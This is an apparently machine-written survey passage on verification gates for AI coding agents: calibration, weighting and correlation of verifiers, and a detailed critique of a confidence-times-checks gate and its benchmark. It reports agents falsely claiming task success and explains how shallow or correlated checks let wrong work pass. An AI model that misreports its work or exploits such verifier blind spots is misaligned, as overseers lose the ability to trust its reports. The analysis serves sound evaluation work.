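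The share of checks an answer passes may need calibrating before it can serve as the probability that the answer is correct. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested this share on chemistry answers that a program had checked against databases. It was overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.111, although it was better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from raw scores to observed results, reduced the ECE to 0.060. The method fits only two numbers, but it requires some answers that are known to be right or wrong.

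Polat and colleagues also tried a consistency signal, which flagged an answer when repeated samples from the same model disagreed. For one type of quantity, it flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's answers, including 94% of the correct ones, so it should have a weight of zero in that case.

Scores from language models and trained verifiers usually do contain information. *UniScale* offers one measurement. *UniScale* (2026) compared a verifier's scores with the truth on 105,840 answers and found an AUROC of 0.807. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wrong answers still scored 0.60 on average, which anyone reading the score as a probability would take to mean "probably correct". (The answers come from only 210 questions, so the sample is less impressive than it looks.)

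Error rates also vary greatly between models. In *HALLMARK*, language models that check citations wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of genuine ones, so a weight measured for one model can't be reused for another. How far to trust a flag depends just as much on how common invented citations are. If 2% of citations are invented, about one in six to one in ten flags from the most precise models are correct, compared with fewer than one in 35 from some other models.

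Training can improve calibration directly. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained a verifier to rate answers from 0 to 10, with a logarithmic reward that heavily penalises confident mistakes. It treats a 10 as a 90% probability to keep training stable. The ratings therefore can't distinguish an answer that is 91% likely to be correct from one that is 99.9% likely, a difference that matters when a false accept would do serious harm. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) calibrates models that score unfinished reasoning. It generates eight continuations of each partial solution and uses the share that reach the right answer as the target. The target therefore moves in steps of 12.5 percentage points, which is also too coarse for high thresholds. It also reflects how likely the agent is to recover from mistakes, so a high score doesn't mean the work so far is correct.

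Weights also go out of date. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that people complain when a gate's reference data ages and it starts to reject good work, but nobody complains when false accepts rise. They propose keeping a fixed set of known good and bad work and running it through each gate after every change to the codebase, which would show any drift in the gate's error rates.

### Learning weights for several verifiers

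Giving every verifier an equal vote avoids estimating weights, but the bad verifiers then cancel out the good ones, as *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) observes. Using only the best verifier avoids this but limits accuracy to that of the one verifier. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined 33 verifiers to pick the best of many answers to a question, and found that weighting them improved success by up to 11.2 percentage points over a plain average. That comparison used the true answers to choose the weights, so an operator without those answers may not achieve the same gain.

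Lee and colleagues tested two ways to weight verifiers without knowing the true answers. An existing method estimates each verifier's error rates from how often the verifiers agree, then applies the textbook weights. It did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 settings because it assumes that verifiers make mistakes independently, and these verifiers shared some mistakes. Their own method, *FUSE*, adjusts for some of this dependence and beat the plain average in all ten settings.

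The results also support counting checks equally when they are about equally good and nearly independent, as the nine verifiers were on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. The plain average chose a correct answer for 63.8% of those problems, the same as *FUSE*. Two standard methods that learned weights from a small number of labelled questions did worse, at 59.1% and 60.2%. On difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test at the limits of expert knowledge, the plain average did slightly worse than choosing an answer at random (51.4% against 52.1%), while *FUSE* reached 54.3%. All these experiments involve choosing the best answer from many, which is easier than deciding whether a particular answer is good enough, because only the ranking has to be right.

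Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, shows that weighting judges by reliability can pick the better answer more often but give worse probabilities. On a benchmark where 38 judges chose the better of two answers, weighting judges by their log-odds of being right raised accuracy from 70.4% for a majority vote to 73.9%. But log loss, the average of −log of the probability given to the true answer, rose from 0.568 to 1.231, which is worse than the 0.693 from always answering 50%. The probabilities were probably far too extreme because the method added up the votes of many similar judges as though they were independent.

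Li argues for keeping weak judges and calibrating the whole panel afterwards. This is sound in theory because an extra judge with known error rates can't make the best possible prediction worse. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the rule that combines the votes can reverse the weaker judge's vote. The experimental support is harder to accept, because the reported loss of about 0.016 after calibration would require the panel to give the right answer a probability of around 98% on average. That is difficult to reconcile with an accuracy of 74%.

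### Spotting errors without fixing them

Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, shows that acting on a score may achieve nothing even when the score separates good work from bad. In one experiment, a small language model carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. A controller asked the model for each decision again in three different wordings and measured how often the answers matched. If fewer than half matched, the controller replaced the decision with a new sample.

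The agreement score separated successful runs from failed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990. Yet the agent succeeded on the same 11 of 30 tasks with the controller as without it, and the replacement decisions were no better than the original ones. When Sethi ran each task three times, all 90 outcomes matched those of the plain agent, but the controller used 4.32 times as many model calls.

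The sample is too small to show that the method never helps. The 90 runs cover only 26 distinct tasks, so an effect of up to 10.9 percentage points remains possible. A follow-up with a larger model on 60 arithmetic problems was even less informative, because the model got only four wrong and a statistically significant result needed at least six changed outcomes. The controllers never replaced an answer. With so few errors, five confidence signals had AUROCs between 0.625 and 0.821, and all their intervals included chance. Sethi recommends counting the initial errors before running such an experiment and reporting how often the gate fired.

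A score with an AUROC of 0.990 would be very valuable for a gate that only holds work back, because it would stop most false accepts. It would not produce more correct work, since that depends on what the agent can do after a rejection. In the study by Polat and colleagues, agents repaired 80% to 97% of flagged errors when the checker supplied the correct value from a database. When the consistency signal flagged an answer without supplying a value, only 46% of the new answers were correct.

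### Checking only when it could change the decision

So far the gate has run all its checks before deciding. When checks take substantial resources, the consequences of error that set the threshold can also determine which checks are worth running. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rely on facts stored in earlier sessions. An agent might have stored a customer's address sixty days ago. Using it unchecked is fine for sending a leaflet but not for shipping something valuable, even though the memory is equally reliable in both cases.

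A check is worth running only if some result would change what the agent does. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the address is wrong, declining to ship costs 1, and a check costs 0.1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. The formulas in the paper then give three ranges:

- If a wrong shipment costs less than 2, the agent should ship without checking.
- If it costs between 2 and 32, the agent should check first and ship only if the check confirms the address.
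- If it costs more than 32, the agent should decline without checking. A confirmed address would still be wrong 2.7% of the time, so the check can no longer save enough to pay for itself.

The researchers built a gate on this principle and tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. They compared it with a policy that had the same information but did not adapt its choice of checks to earlier results. Both policies let through every safe action and no harmful ones. The adaptive gate spent 33.9% less on checks, and the agent went ahead in 44.2% of cases, compared with 38.8% under the other policy. Running every check cost more than either policy and still let harmful actions through in 23.7% of cases. In another test, which varied only the size of the possible loss, the gate checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases.

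The agents' recorded confidence in their memories had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.319. A model that also used features such as a memory's age and source, followed by a calibration step, reduced the error to 0.082.

The zero rate of harmful actions covers only mistakes that come from faulty memories. When all of its errors are counted, the agent did harm in 7.0% of runs. The results were also weaker in AppWorld, a second simulated environment, where the researchers transferred only the part of the gate that decides whether to check, proceed or decline. Checks cost 21.3% less than under the comparison policy, but harmful actions got through in 7.9% of cases. The agent completed 28.0% of tasks, against 30.5% with the comparison policy and 35.5% with no gate. Wang and colleagues also had to specify how bad each kind of mistake was, either by hand or from training data. An operator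 who understates how bad an error is lowers the threshold for every action that could cause it, and the check results won't reveal the mistake.

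## Multiplying confidence by the share of checks passed

A tolerant gate counts how many checks pass, and a graded rule turns their results into a confidence figure. The gate that Pitsane and Mogale published in July 2026 does both and multiplies the two numbers. The agent advances when

C × V ≥ τ,

where V is the share of checks that pass, C is a running confidence and τ is the threshold. C and V both lie between 0 and 1. Pitsane and Mogale call this a Heaviside gate, after the mathematical step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point.

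After each attempt, and before comparing C × V with τ, the program raises C by

ΔC = λV × exp(sV) × (1 − C), with λ = 0.15 and s = 2,

and caps the result at 1. (The paper writes β for s.) Pitsane and Mogale describe C as the model's confidence, but nothing the model reports about its own certainty enters the formula. C depends only on its starting value and on the values of V so far.

Their published loop also requires every check to give the same answer on the state the agent claims as on the real one. The agent makes this claim in a structured summary of its changes at the end of each response. The gate therefore also stays shut for an agent that did the work correctly but described it wrongly.

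### What the threshold guarantees

The theorem for τ = 1 is the strict gate's guarantee. It holds because neither C nor V can exceed 1, so their product equals 1 only if both equal 1, and V equals 1 only if every check passes.

When τ = 1 − ε, the corollary gives a weaker guarantee that at most a share ε of the checks can fail. C is at most 1, so C × V can reach 1 − ε only if V is at least 1 − ε.

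In the software, however, V is a weighted average of scores from several checkers, including one that inspects files and one that runs tests. The theorem still holds as long as every weight is above zero, but the corollary does not. Suppose one check out of ten has 55% of the weight and the other nine have 5% each. A threshold of 0.85 then allows three checks to fail, which is 30% of them, while the corollary's limit is 15%. With unequal weights, ε limits the total weight of the failed checks, but the share of checks that fail can be much larger than ε.

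### What the confidence score does

If every check passes, V is 1 and the update adds 0.15 × e² × (1 − C), or 1.108 × (1 − C). This is more than the remaining distance to 1, so C reaches its cap in one update, whatever its previous value, and the gate opens. At τ = 1, only a step that passes every check can open the gate, so the confidence score does not affect the decision.

This works only because λ happens to be large enough. If λ were below e⁻² (about 0.135), C would approach 1 without reaching it, and in exact arithmetic a gate with τ = 1 would never let perfect work through. The paper's continuous version of the confidence formula has the same problem at any λ.

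When τ is below 1, confidence does affect the decision. Suppose an agent's work fails the same one of seven equally weighted checks on every attempt, so V is always 6/7, or about 0.857. Suppose also that C starts at 0.5, τ is 0.85, and the agent's summary admits the failure, so the claimed and real states agree.

| Attempt | C after the update | C × V | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.857 | 0.73 | Holds |
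| 2 | 0.959 | 0.82 | Holds |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.847 | Holds |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.854 | Opens |

The gate opens on the fourth attempt even though the agent has repaired nothing. The benchmark described below allowed three retries after the first attempt, so this would be the last attempt allowed. Any starting value from 0 to 0.64, including the 0.5 used here, gives the same four decisions, and a higher one opens the gate sooner.

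The cause is that ΔC is never negative. Even when half the checks fail, C moves a fifth of the way towards 1, and when all of them fail, it doesn't change. C in effect counts the agent's attempts, giving more weight to those that pass more checks, so it can rise to nearly 1 while the work remains wrong.

Repeated failure should lower confidence. Suppose the failing check has the error rates of the running example and errs independently on each run. It would fail correct work four times in a row about once in six million cases, but would do the same to work with a defect it can detect 81% of the time. Four failures are so much likelier with a defect that they are overwhelming evidence of one, yet C rises from 0.5 to 0.997 over those four attempts.

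C also controls the feedback the agent receives after a hold. As C rises, the program reports a smaller share of the failed checks and words its demands less strictly. Once C reaches 0.95, on the second attempt in this example, the program reports only a tenth of the failures, rounded up. An agent that keeps failing several checks can therefore receive less information about them on later attempts.

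Confidence C carries over from one step to the next and never falls, so one step with no failed checks fixes it at 1 for the rest of the run. From then on, the rule is V ≥ τ, where V is the share of checks passed, which is an ordinary limit on the share of failed checks. Before that point, C can only delay the gate's opening, because C × V is never larger than V.

In the running example, about 66% of steps pass all ten checks if the defects are local, so C usually reaches 1 within the first few steps. Once it does, the gate with τ = 0.85 allows one failure in ten, like the tolerant gate with c = 1, and accepts most local defects. If no step has passed every check yet and C starts at 0.5, a step that fails the same check each time cannot proceed until its second attempt.

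### The benchmark

Pitsane and Mogale tested the gate on small synthetic programming tasks from five families, such as setting up a web application or moving data between database formats. Each task had four to eight checks that the agent could see and one hidden test. Each model worked once without the gate, reporting its own success, and once with the gate at τ = 1 and up to three retries. A false completion is a run that ends with a claim of success while at least one check fails.

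| Model | Tasks | False completions without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25 | 4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 7% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 | 45% | 35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20 | 35% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 25% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
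| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 33% | 33% |

The paper emphasises the first two rows, but they are based on three runs, two by Llama 3.3 70B and one by GPT-OSS 120B. The largest drop, on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, was from eight runs to four. Even if four tasks improved and none got worse, four changed results would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Pitsane and Mogale also conclude that the gate brings weak and strong models to about the same low rate. This fits the first three rows, but across the whole table the rate with the gate ranges from 0% to 40%.

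Pitsane and Mogale reconcile the 40% rate with a theorem that rules out failed checks at τ = 1 by explaining that the remaining cases are mostly runs that used up their retries. The gate never opened in those runs, and the log lists the checks that failed. They call these runs "honest halts" and say the rate would be 0% "by construction" if they counted only the successes that the gate certified.

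This reply is correct, and an operator is much better off with a halt than with a false report of success. But if the gate can't certify a step with a failed check, the right-hand column mainly shows how many tasks were still unfinished when the retries ran out. The fall from 40% to 20% then means that retries repaired about half of GPT-4o's failures, and the unchanged rows mean that retries made no net improvement.

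The 0% also does not show that certified work is correct, because the benchmark defines a false completion by the same checks that the gate uses. Wrong work that passes every check counts as a success. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this circularity by labelling their altered files before the gate runs. To estimate α on this benchmark, someone would need to judge the finished programs by a separate standard.

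The checks are also shallow. The hidden test for Flask web applications imports the program and confirms that an application object exists, so a program whose login page accepts any password could pass.

Some of the halts may be false rejects. Six models, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models, all halted on exactly 20% of tasks, with an average V of about 0.97. One failed check out of eight on a fifth of the tasks would produce these numbers. The tasks came from five families, so a check in one family may have failed regardless of what the agent wrote, perhaps because the test machine lacked a software package. Llama 3.3 70B passed all its tasks, so the fault would have to be in the setup used for the other models. Reading a few of the failed programs would show whether the check was at fault.

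Other experiments in the paper add little about correctness:

- With Llama 3.3 70B, Pitsane and Mogale varied which checkers were active. False completions were 0% in all five arrangements, but retries rose from 0.03 per step with the file checks alone to 0.63 with everything switched on. The extra checkers seem to have cost retries without preventing any false completions.
- A short trial used up to ten real GitHub issues per model from SWE-bench Lite, but it checked only whether the patched files existed and parsed. Two models had no false completions with or without the gate, and a third had 20% both ways.
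- In eight projects of five steps each, the average share of failed checks at committed steps fell from 6.6% at the first step to 3.1% at the fourth. A gate with τ = 1 commits a step only if that share is zero, so these figures must include checks that the gate did not apply, or come from a lower threshold.

The gate raised the average time per task from 6.1 to 20.0 seconds for GPT-5.5 but lowered it from 11.9 to 5.3 seconds for Llama 3.3 70B. Pitsane and Mogale attribute Llama's speedup to the gate committing the step before the model writes its closing remarks. But in their published loop, the checks start only after the model's response is complete, and the gated Llama runs averaged 0.8 retries. Varying delays in the free service that hosted the model seem a more likely cause.

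Pitsane and Mogale have also used the gate since early 2026 in a coding environment developed at Mankind Research Labs. The environment's interface is not allowed to report more progress than the gate has committed, so the progress bar for launching a program stops at 99% until a check finds the program running. The design is sensible, but they report no error rates from this use.

### The threshold sweep

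Pitsane and Mogale also ran the gate at five thresholds. The false completion rate was 5% at τ = 0.85 and 0% at 0.5, 0.7, 0.95 and 1. They conclude that the relation between threshold and error is not monotonic and that τ = 1 is the only safe setting.

The 5% is probably a single run. One run is 5% of about 20 runs, and the sweep was one of three sets of experiments that used 250 runs in total. If every threshold had the same number of runs, at most two runs can have gone wrong at the 0.85 threshold.

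Twenty runs per threshold are too few to distinguish a 5% false-completion rate from zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the usual error bars for language-model tests are too narrow with fewer than a few hundred data points. When a test records no failures, these error bars have zero width, which wrongly suggests certainty. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula that works better in small samples. For 20 runs, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.9% to 23.6% with one false completion and 0% to 16.1% with none, so the two ranges largely overlap.

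Pitsane and Mogale attribute the leak to the gate's arithmetic. With C at about 0.9 and V at about 0.95, which they describe as one failure in seven checks, the product is about 0.86 and clears the 0.85 threshold. But if the seven checks have equal weights, one failure gives a V of 0.857 and a product of 0.77, which is below the threshold. A V of 0.95 would need one failure in 20 equally weighted checks, or a failed check with only 5% of the weight.

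The paper's other results suggest that the checks have equal weights. Llama 3.1 8B had one false completion in 30 tasks and an average V of 99.52%, which matches the average of 29 perfect scores and one score of 6/7. At τ = 0.85, the gate could still have let through one failed check in seven, but only after repeated attempts or an earlier clean step had raised C to about 0.992.

They say the leak disappeared at 0.7 and 0.5 because the agent happened to satisfy the failing check by the final commit. This can't be right for any fixed sequence of attempts, because every false completion at 0.85 is also a false completion at any lower threshold. Suppose the gate at 0.85 opens on an attempt that still has a failed check. On the same attempts, a gate at 0.7 opens at that point or earlier. If it opens earlier, that attempt must also have a failed check, because clean work would have opened the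 gate at 0.85 too.

The rates can therefore fall at lower thresholds only if the agent produced different work in those runs, as language models often do when they repeat a task. An experimenter can remove this noise by recording the attempts once and applying each rule to the same record. *PPTBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents rebuild slides, does this with three rounds of judging for each piece of work. At one setting, 421 of 500 results passed when one favourable round was enough, 404 when a majority was needed and 366 when all three had to be favourable. The number of passes cannot rise as the rule gets stricter, because every result that passes a stricter rule also passes a looser one.

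Even with more runs, the sweep would have tested fewer settings than it seems to. With equal weights and C at 1, the number of failures each threshold allows depends on how many checks a task has, which ranged from five to nine, counting the hidden test.

| Threshold (τ) | Failures allowed, 5 checks | 7 checks | 9 checks | Reported false completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0% |
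| 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Thresholds of 0.95 and 1 are equivalent on these tasks. The most permissive threshold, 0.5, would have let through work that failed nearly half its checks, yet it produced no false completions, probably because the agent's final work rarely failed any check and there was almost nothing to reject. A useful sweep of thresholds would need an agent that fails often, or work with known defects.

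### Is 1 the only safe threshold?

The case for τ = 1 comes from the algebra, and the sweep adds no further support. With m equally weighted checks, one failure lowers V to 1 − 1/m. Any threshold above that value keeps the gate closed after a failure, while a threshold at or below it allows the gate to open if C is high enough. With seven checks that value is about 0.857, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps the gate closed after any failure, just as a threshold of 1 does.

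Only τ = 1 keeps the gate strict however the set of checks changes. At τ = 0.95, a team that adds a twentieth check to make its gate stricter would instead allow one failed check. With unequal weights, the gate is strict only if τ is above 1 minus the smallest weight, a limit that is even easier to cross by accident. "Safe" also has a narrow meaning here, since a strict gate with imperfect checks still passes some wrong steps and holds some correct ones.

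An operator who sets τ = 1 needs neither C nor V, because a program can test whether every check passed. That test also avoids a rounding problem. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so ten weights of 0.1 can add up to slightly less than 1, and a gate that compares the weighted sum with 1 would then never open.

Pitsane and Mogale want to allow advisory checks and suggest giving them lower weights. Lower weights have no effect at τ = 1, where a failed check with any weight above zero keeps the gate shut, so advisory checks need a separate rule.

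Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such a rule in *JoyFrontBench* to grade web applications written by coding agents. A core task passes only if all its mandatory criteria pass and at least 80% of all its criteria pass. An application succeeds only if it runs and every core task passes. A task can therefore pass with minor faults, but not if it lacks an essential, such as saving a user's changes so that they remain after a reload. The researchers chose the 80% threshold on a separate set of 30 problems and fixed it before the main test.

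Across five models on the 70 test problems, the average task score was 87.7%, but only 51.5% of applications succeeded. On the separate set, 32.3% of the unsuccessful runs had an average task score of at least 90%. A gate based only on that average, with a threshold of 90%, would have let all of these runs through.

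## Checks that miss the same errors

Most of the calculations so far assume that checks make mistakes independently, so a wrong step that gets past one check is no more likely than any other wrong step to get past the next. Real checks often miss the same errors, and when they do, a long list of checks may be little better than a short one.

### If the checks were independent

A gate passes a correct answer with probability β and a wrong one with probability α, so by Bayes' rule, passing the gate multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by β/α. Aksu proves that passing k independent gates with the same error rates multiplies the odds by (β/α)ᵏ, because a correct answer passes all k with probability βᵏ and a wrong one with probability αᵏ. The share of accepted answers that are wrong therefore falls exponentially as gates are added.

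Suppose half of all answers are correct, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones. Each gate then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 3.33. Five gates give a reliability of 99.8%, six are enough for 99.9%, and ten give 99.9994%.

### Why later checks add less

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models partly correlated gates, a case Aksu left open. Each wrong answer has its own α, the probability that the verifier accepts it, which stays the same at every gate. An obvious arithmetic slip might pass a gate 2% of the time, and a fluent proof with a subtle gap 95% of the time.

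The first gate receives all the wrong answers and accepts the average share, 30%. Convincing errors are more likely to pass, so the second gate receives a more convincing set and accepts more than 30% of it. The third gate accepts an even larger share.

A wrong answer passes k gates with probability mₖ, which is the average of αᵏ over all wrong answers. If p is the share of answers that were correct at the start, and no gate rejects correct work, the reliability after k gates is

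rₖ = p / (p + (1 − p)mₖ).

To get numbers, Han assumes that α follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The mean is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The verdicts are independent when ρ is 0 and always identical when ρ is 1. A mean of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3 give a = 0.7 and b = 1.63. After j gates, the next gate accepts a fraction (a + j)/(a + b + j) of the remaining wrong answers.

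| Gate | Share of remaining wrong answers it accepts | Wrong answers left out of 1,000 | Left if gates were independent | Reliability | Reliability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 300 | 300 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 153 | 90 | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 95 | 27 | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 74% | 49 | 2.4 | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 18 | 0.006 | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

If an operator assumes the checks are independent, their estimate of the share of accepted answers that are wrong will be too low by a factor of 20 at five gates and about 3,000 at ten. The first row is the same either way, so error rates measured on a single check are still right, and the mistake comes from multiplying them together.

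In this model, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to k⁻ᵇ, so doubling the number of gates, k, divides it by only about three. Reaching 99.9% reliability takes about 65 gates instead of six. Correlation can justify running more checks, because more errors remain for the later ones to catch. If one percentage point of reliability is worth running ten checks, it is best to run six independent checks but 15 correlated ones.

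### Errors that no check catches

Some wrong answers may pass every time. Call their share of all wrong answers w. Enough gates will remove every other wrong answer, but a share (1 − p)w of all answers will still be wrong and accepted. The reliability can therefore never exceed

p / (p + (1 − p)w).

If a fraction w of wrong answers always passes, all the gates together can multiply the starting odds that an answer is correct by at most 1/w. For example, if half of the answers are correct and w is 0.1, an answer that passes every gate has at most a 90.9% chance of being correct.

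The running example has a similar ceiling if some defects are invisible to all ten checks. Suppose one wrong step in ten has an invisible defect and the rest have spread defects. A step with an invisible defect is as likely to pass the checks as a correct step, so the odds that a step is correct can rise from 4 to 1 to at most 40 to 1, a reliability of 97.6%. The strict gate with ten checks already reaches 97.5%, compared with 99.97% when every defect was visible. A hundred more checks of the same kind would add less than a tenth of a percentage point and would reject most correct steps.

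### When correct answers are refused too

Han also considers verifiers that reject some correct answers. Each correct answer has its own probability of passing, averaging 67%, and the probabilities for wrong answers are unchanged. Passing a single gate still more than doubles the odds that an answer is correct.

| Gates | Reliability | Reliability if independent | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
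| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 67% |
| 2 | 75.1% | 83.2% | 46% |
| 5 | 78.7% | 98.2% | 18% |
| 10 | 75.1% | 99.97% | 6% |
| 20 | 62.3% | almost 100% | 1% |

Reliability peaks at five gates and then falls. The fifth gate accepts 75.0% of the correct answers that reach it and 74.2% of the wrong ones, so it still raises reliability slightly. The sixth accepts 76.5% of the correct answers and 77.7% of the wrong ones, so it lowers reliability. In this example, correct answers that almost always pass are rarer than wrong answers that almost always pass, so a long series of gates eventually removes correct answers faster than wrong ones. When the reverse is true, adding gates keeps raising reliability.

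The decline has limited practical importance because five gates already refuse 82% of correct answers, and an operator would probably notice that long before reaching twenty gates. Real false rejects may also follow a different pattern. In the study by Yin and colleagues, most came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. If refusals are concentrated like this, correct answers to the other tasks pass almost every time, even with more checks.

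### Measurements on real verifiers

Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but other researchers have measured how often real verifiers share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. There were 1,000 items, each with labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as the truth. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

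effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%.

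The unanimous verdicts are the closest match to a strict gate. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Some of the errors may reflect ambiguous questions, since the sample deliberately included items on which people disagree. But on 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current, so the exact figures may not hold for today's judges.

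Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found shared errors in the recorded verdicts of eight language-model judges on mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges. If the judges had made errors independently at their average rate, the figure would have been about 15%.

Iyengar also compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls. On the mathematics problems, the vote raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The likelihood ratio fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79, so the eight extra calls achieved nothing. On graduate-level science questions, the vote reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%. The system then submitted a correct answer up to 4.8 percentage points more often. Voting strengthens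 whatever most judges already believe, so it helps only if most judges see through most errors. (A strict gate can't accept more wrong answers when a judge is added, but the new judge may remove very few.)

A model that checks its own work is an obvious case of shared errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same error either in a model's own answer or in the user's message, and compared how often the model still reached the right result. Across 14 models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Han cites this widely quoted figure as the share of models' own errors that survive self-checking. That overstates the evidence, because the errors were planted and the figure is a relative difference between two conditions.

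In Tsui's main test, reasoning models showed little or no difference between the two conditions. Tsui also took real errors that models had left uncorrected and presented them as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A fresh copy of the same model may therefore catch few of the errors the model missed. In RUIBench, however, a fresh model recognised most of the false claims of success, perhaps because the camera frames plainly showed the failure.

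### The effect on strict gates and graded rules

When checks are correlated, each one added to a strict gate improves it less than the product of their error rates suggests. The gate may still reject as much correct work as it would with independent checks, because checks that miss the same defects can fail good work for unrelated reasons. In the running example with invisible defects, the ten checks still reject 18% of correct steps.

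For a graded rule, the danger is false confidence. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 and a judge's approval multiplies them by 4, which gives 16 to 1, or 94.1%. An operator asks the same judge three times and gets the same answer each time because the judge repeats its reasoning. The second and third approvals add no evidence, so the odds are still 16 to 1. A rule that adds the weights counts the approval three times and gives 256 to 1, or 99.6%.

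This can happen even when the error rates for the individual checks are accurate. In the running example with one invisible defect in ten, each check passes 98% of correct steps and 54.8% of wrong ones. If a step passes all ten checks, adding the ten weights gives a 99.93% probability that it is correct, but the true probability is 97.5%. The rule therefore implies one error in about 1,300 such steps, when the actual rate is about one in 40. If the operator requires 99% confidence before an irreversible action, the gate will allow the action even though the true probability is below that threshold.

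A graded rule can allow for correlation by giving later passes less weight. With the error rates in Han's first table, the first pass multiplies the odds by 3.33, the second by 1.96, the third by 1.60 and the tenth by 1.17. The operator can also calibrate the total score against known results, as with the panels of judges discussed earlier. Calibration corrects the stated probability but adds no evidence about the errors that the checks miss. If no check can detect a tenth of the errors, a well-calibrated score for the running example cannot exceed 97.6%.

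### Estimating the correlation

Two verdicts on each wrong answer are enough for an estimate. The operator collects answers that are known to be wrong, runs the verifier twice on each, and records two figures: m₁, the share of all verdicts that are passes, and m₂, the share of wrong answers that pass both times. The correlation is

ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁)).

The numerator is the share of wrong answers that pass twice, minus the share expected if the verdicts were independent. If 30% of verdicts on wrong answers are passes, we would expect 90 in 1,000 wrong answers to pass twice under independence. If 153 do, then ρ = (0.153 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.30. The beta parameters follow from a + b = 1/ρ − 1 = 2.33 and a = 0.3 × 2.33 = 0.7. Every entry in Han's first table can be computed from these parameters.

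In a simulation with 4,000 wrong answers and a true correlation of 0.30, Han estimated the correlation at 0.274 from two verdicts per answer and almost exactly from three or more. The estimate is much less precise with only 100 wrong answers, where the 95% interval around an estimate of 0.30 runs from about 0.1 to 0.5. Reliability after five gates would be 98.9% at the low end of that interval and 90.4% at the high end.

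The ceiling is harder to estimate than the correlation. Han simulated one case in which a tenth of the errors always passed and another in which the same tenth passed 97% of the time. The ceilings are 91% and 100%, but the two cases looked nearly identical with five verdicts per answer, and it took about 50 verdicts per answer to tell them apart. Han also fitted the model to eight verdicts per answer and predicted a reliability of 95.4% after five gates, when the true figure was 95.3%. This was an easy test because the simulated errors came from the same family of curves that the method fits. It shows that the arithmetic works, but not that real errors follow a beta distribution.

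The wrong answers used to test a gate must come from the agent it will check. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had GPT-4o-mini judge answers to school mathematics problems from models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a model 28 times larger, presumably because stronger models make more convincing mistakes. If an operator upgrades the agent but keeps the old gate, the agent may therefore make fewer errors while the gate accepts a larger share of them.

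Somebody must also establish, without relying on the verifier, which answers are wrong. In another experiment, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small model on corrections of the answers the verifier had rejected. The verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single training run, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

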